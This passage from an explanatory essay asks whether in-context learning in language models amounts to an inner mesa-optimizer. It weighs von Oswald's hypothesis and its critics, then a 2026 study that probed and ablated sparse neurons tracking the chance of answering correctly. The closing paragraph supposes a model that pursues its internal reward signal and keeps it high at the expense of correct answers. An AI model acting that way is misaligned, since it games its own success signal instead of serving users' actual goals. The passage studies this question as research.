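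Von Oswald was bolder in the 2023 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, hypothesizing that training on next-token prediction produces a gradient-based mesa-optimizer. A sceptical forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, asked how GPT would determine the loss from a prompt in ordinary language. In regression, a fixed rule can identify which number is the target, but a paragraph of English that describes a task and gives two examples has no fixed place for targets, so a model must interpret the paragraph before it can fit them.

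The model may not need to fit anything, because examples may mostly help it locate a task it already knows, as the blogger nostalgebraist argued for GPT-3. On this view, a few sums in the prompt show that arithmetic comes next, but the model could already do arithmetic. If so, the prompt changes the model's belief about which task is under way, and describing the change in terms of an inner loss adds little. There is probably no sharp line between locating a task and learning one. A weather model that adapts to longer and longer rainy spells, then to changing patterns of spells, gradually becomes a general learner without acquiring a goal at any particular point.

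The most relevant later evidence concerns an internal reward signal, not an internal regression loss. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction, even before the model had written a word. Other neurons tracked sudden changes in the chance of success. Their activation rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made an error.

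They then set the most predictive 1 percent of neurons to zero in a model with seven billion parameters, one layer at a time. Across four layers, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent. Removing randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6 percent. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where accuracy changed by less than four points in either direction.

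Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those might damage reasoning for other reasons. If the result holds, the model has one part of an inner learner with its own reward signal. But an estimate of whether an answer will be right is a belief about success, and the experiments don't show that the model chooses its words to raise that estimate. One could test this by artificially raising the signal partway through a wrong solution. A model that used the signal as information might stop checking its work, while one that pursued it for its own sake should, if it can affect the signal, favor actions that keep it high over actions that make the answer correct.
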